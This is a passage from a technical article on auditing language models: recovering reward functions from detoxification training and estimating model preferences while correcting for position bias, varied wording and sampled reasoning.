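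The method pairs non-toxic text, which stands for the trained model's behaviour, with toxic text, which stands for the model before training. It describes each text by the original model's internal activations and looks for a weighted sum of them that scores the non-toxic text higher. Pairs where the toxic text scores higher count more heavily against a candidate sum. On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered rewards classified 84.15 percent correctly for the smaller model and 88.52 percent for the larger one, although the paper's abstract reports up to 85 percent.

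Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train new models. On one set of prompts, the smaller model had a 12.4 percent probability of producing toxic text before reinforcement learning, 6.7 percent after training on the original reward and 6.2 percent after training on the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7, 22.2 and 22.3 percent.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem because the analysts already knew what they were looking for. They sorted the training text into toxic and non-toxic, which gave the method much of the answer, and an ordinary toxicity classifier could have learned the same distinction. An auditor who didn't know what the developers had rewarded couldn't choose the pairs this way. But with access to both versions of a model, the auditor could calculate the change in log-odds for many different pairs of answers and look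 for what the favoured answers had in common.

The recovered reward was also far from unique. Training for 60 epochs (rounds) produced 60 different reward models for the smaller language model. Eight that classified text about equally well gave it quite different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic ones. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. But it is a limitation for someone trying to find out which reward a particular model was trained on. The difference matters because models trained on these two kinds of reward may behave differently when they can also produce no text.

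### Position, wording and reasoning

Some researchers ask language models about their preferences directly. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between two written outcomes, presented each pair in both orders, and averaged the choice probabilities. They then fitted a random utility model with normally distributed noise, in which an average probability of 0.5 means that the two outcomes have the same mean utility.

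Presenting both orders matters because models often favour an option for its position. A model that always picks the first option chooses each outcome half the time on average, the same as a model that splits evenly in both orders. Averaging can also make a real preference look weaker. Suppose an outcome's advantage adds 1 to its log-odds, while being listed first adds 3 and being listed second subtracts 3. The model chooses the better outcome with probability 0.98 when it comes first and 0.12 when it comes second. The average is 0.55, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.20 rather than 1.

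When the probabilities are available, it is better to average the log-odds. Here they are 4 and −2, which average to 1, the correct advantage. This works only if position shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both directions. One test is whether the corrected log-odds for A over B and B over C add up to those for A over C. It also helps to let the model answer that the outcomes are equally good, which a forced choice between two labels doesn't allow.

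If the model answers in its own words, it can express the same answer in many ways. "Yes", "Yes, it is" and "That's right" are separate sequences of tokens, and an observer who looks at only one of them will underestimate how often the model agrees. If the model were trained with an ordinary entropy bonus, adding up their probabilities would bring back the problem of the red and blue buses. Comparing the model with a reference model avoids this problem. If every wording of an answer earns the same reward, training multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, so the formula also holds for the totals. The number of wordings affects both models equally, so it cancels.

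Nobody can list every wording of a long answer, so in practice an observer samples answers and sorts them by meaning. Sinha and colleagues do this in their training method, which estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in a group of samples. With a group of eight, any outcome that appears has an estimated probability of at least one eighth.

Models that reason in writing before they answer cause a similar problem. Once a model has written out its reasoning, the final answer may be almost certain. The probability of the answer to the original question is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

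$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{z} P(\text{reasoning } z)\; P(\text{answer} \mid \text{reasoning } z)$$

Suppose 55 percent of the chains of reasoning a model samples lead it to choose A with probability 0.99, and the rest lead it to choose B with probability 0.99. Overall, it chooses A with probability of about 0.55. An observer who reads the answer's probability after a single chain will find log-odds of 4.6 for whichever option that chain favours, but the correct figure, calculated from the overall probability, is 0.2 in favour of A.

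In such a case, the model makes the choice earlier, while it is reasoning. *R^3* (2026) cites evidence that a few uncertain tokens, called *forking tokens*, disproportionately affect how varied a model's reasoning is. In *Long-MDR*, an early decision with low entropy can determine which source an agent relies on and what it can still find many steps later.

The sum has too many terms to calculate, so the observer has to estimate it by sampling reasoning. Reading the exact probability of A at the end of each sample, instead of counting the answers, barely improves the estimate. In the example, it lowers the standard error from 0.050 to 0.049 with 100 samples.

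If the reward depends only on the final answer, the comparison with the reference still works, but the observer has to sample answers from both models. Suppose the reference chooses the first answer 90 percent of the time and the trained model 50 percent. The log-odds of that answer have changed by −2.2, and an estimate of this change from 100 samples of each model has a standard error of about 0.4. That is enough to show which answer training favoured, but the estimated difference in reward could easily be wrong by a third.
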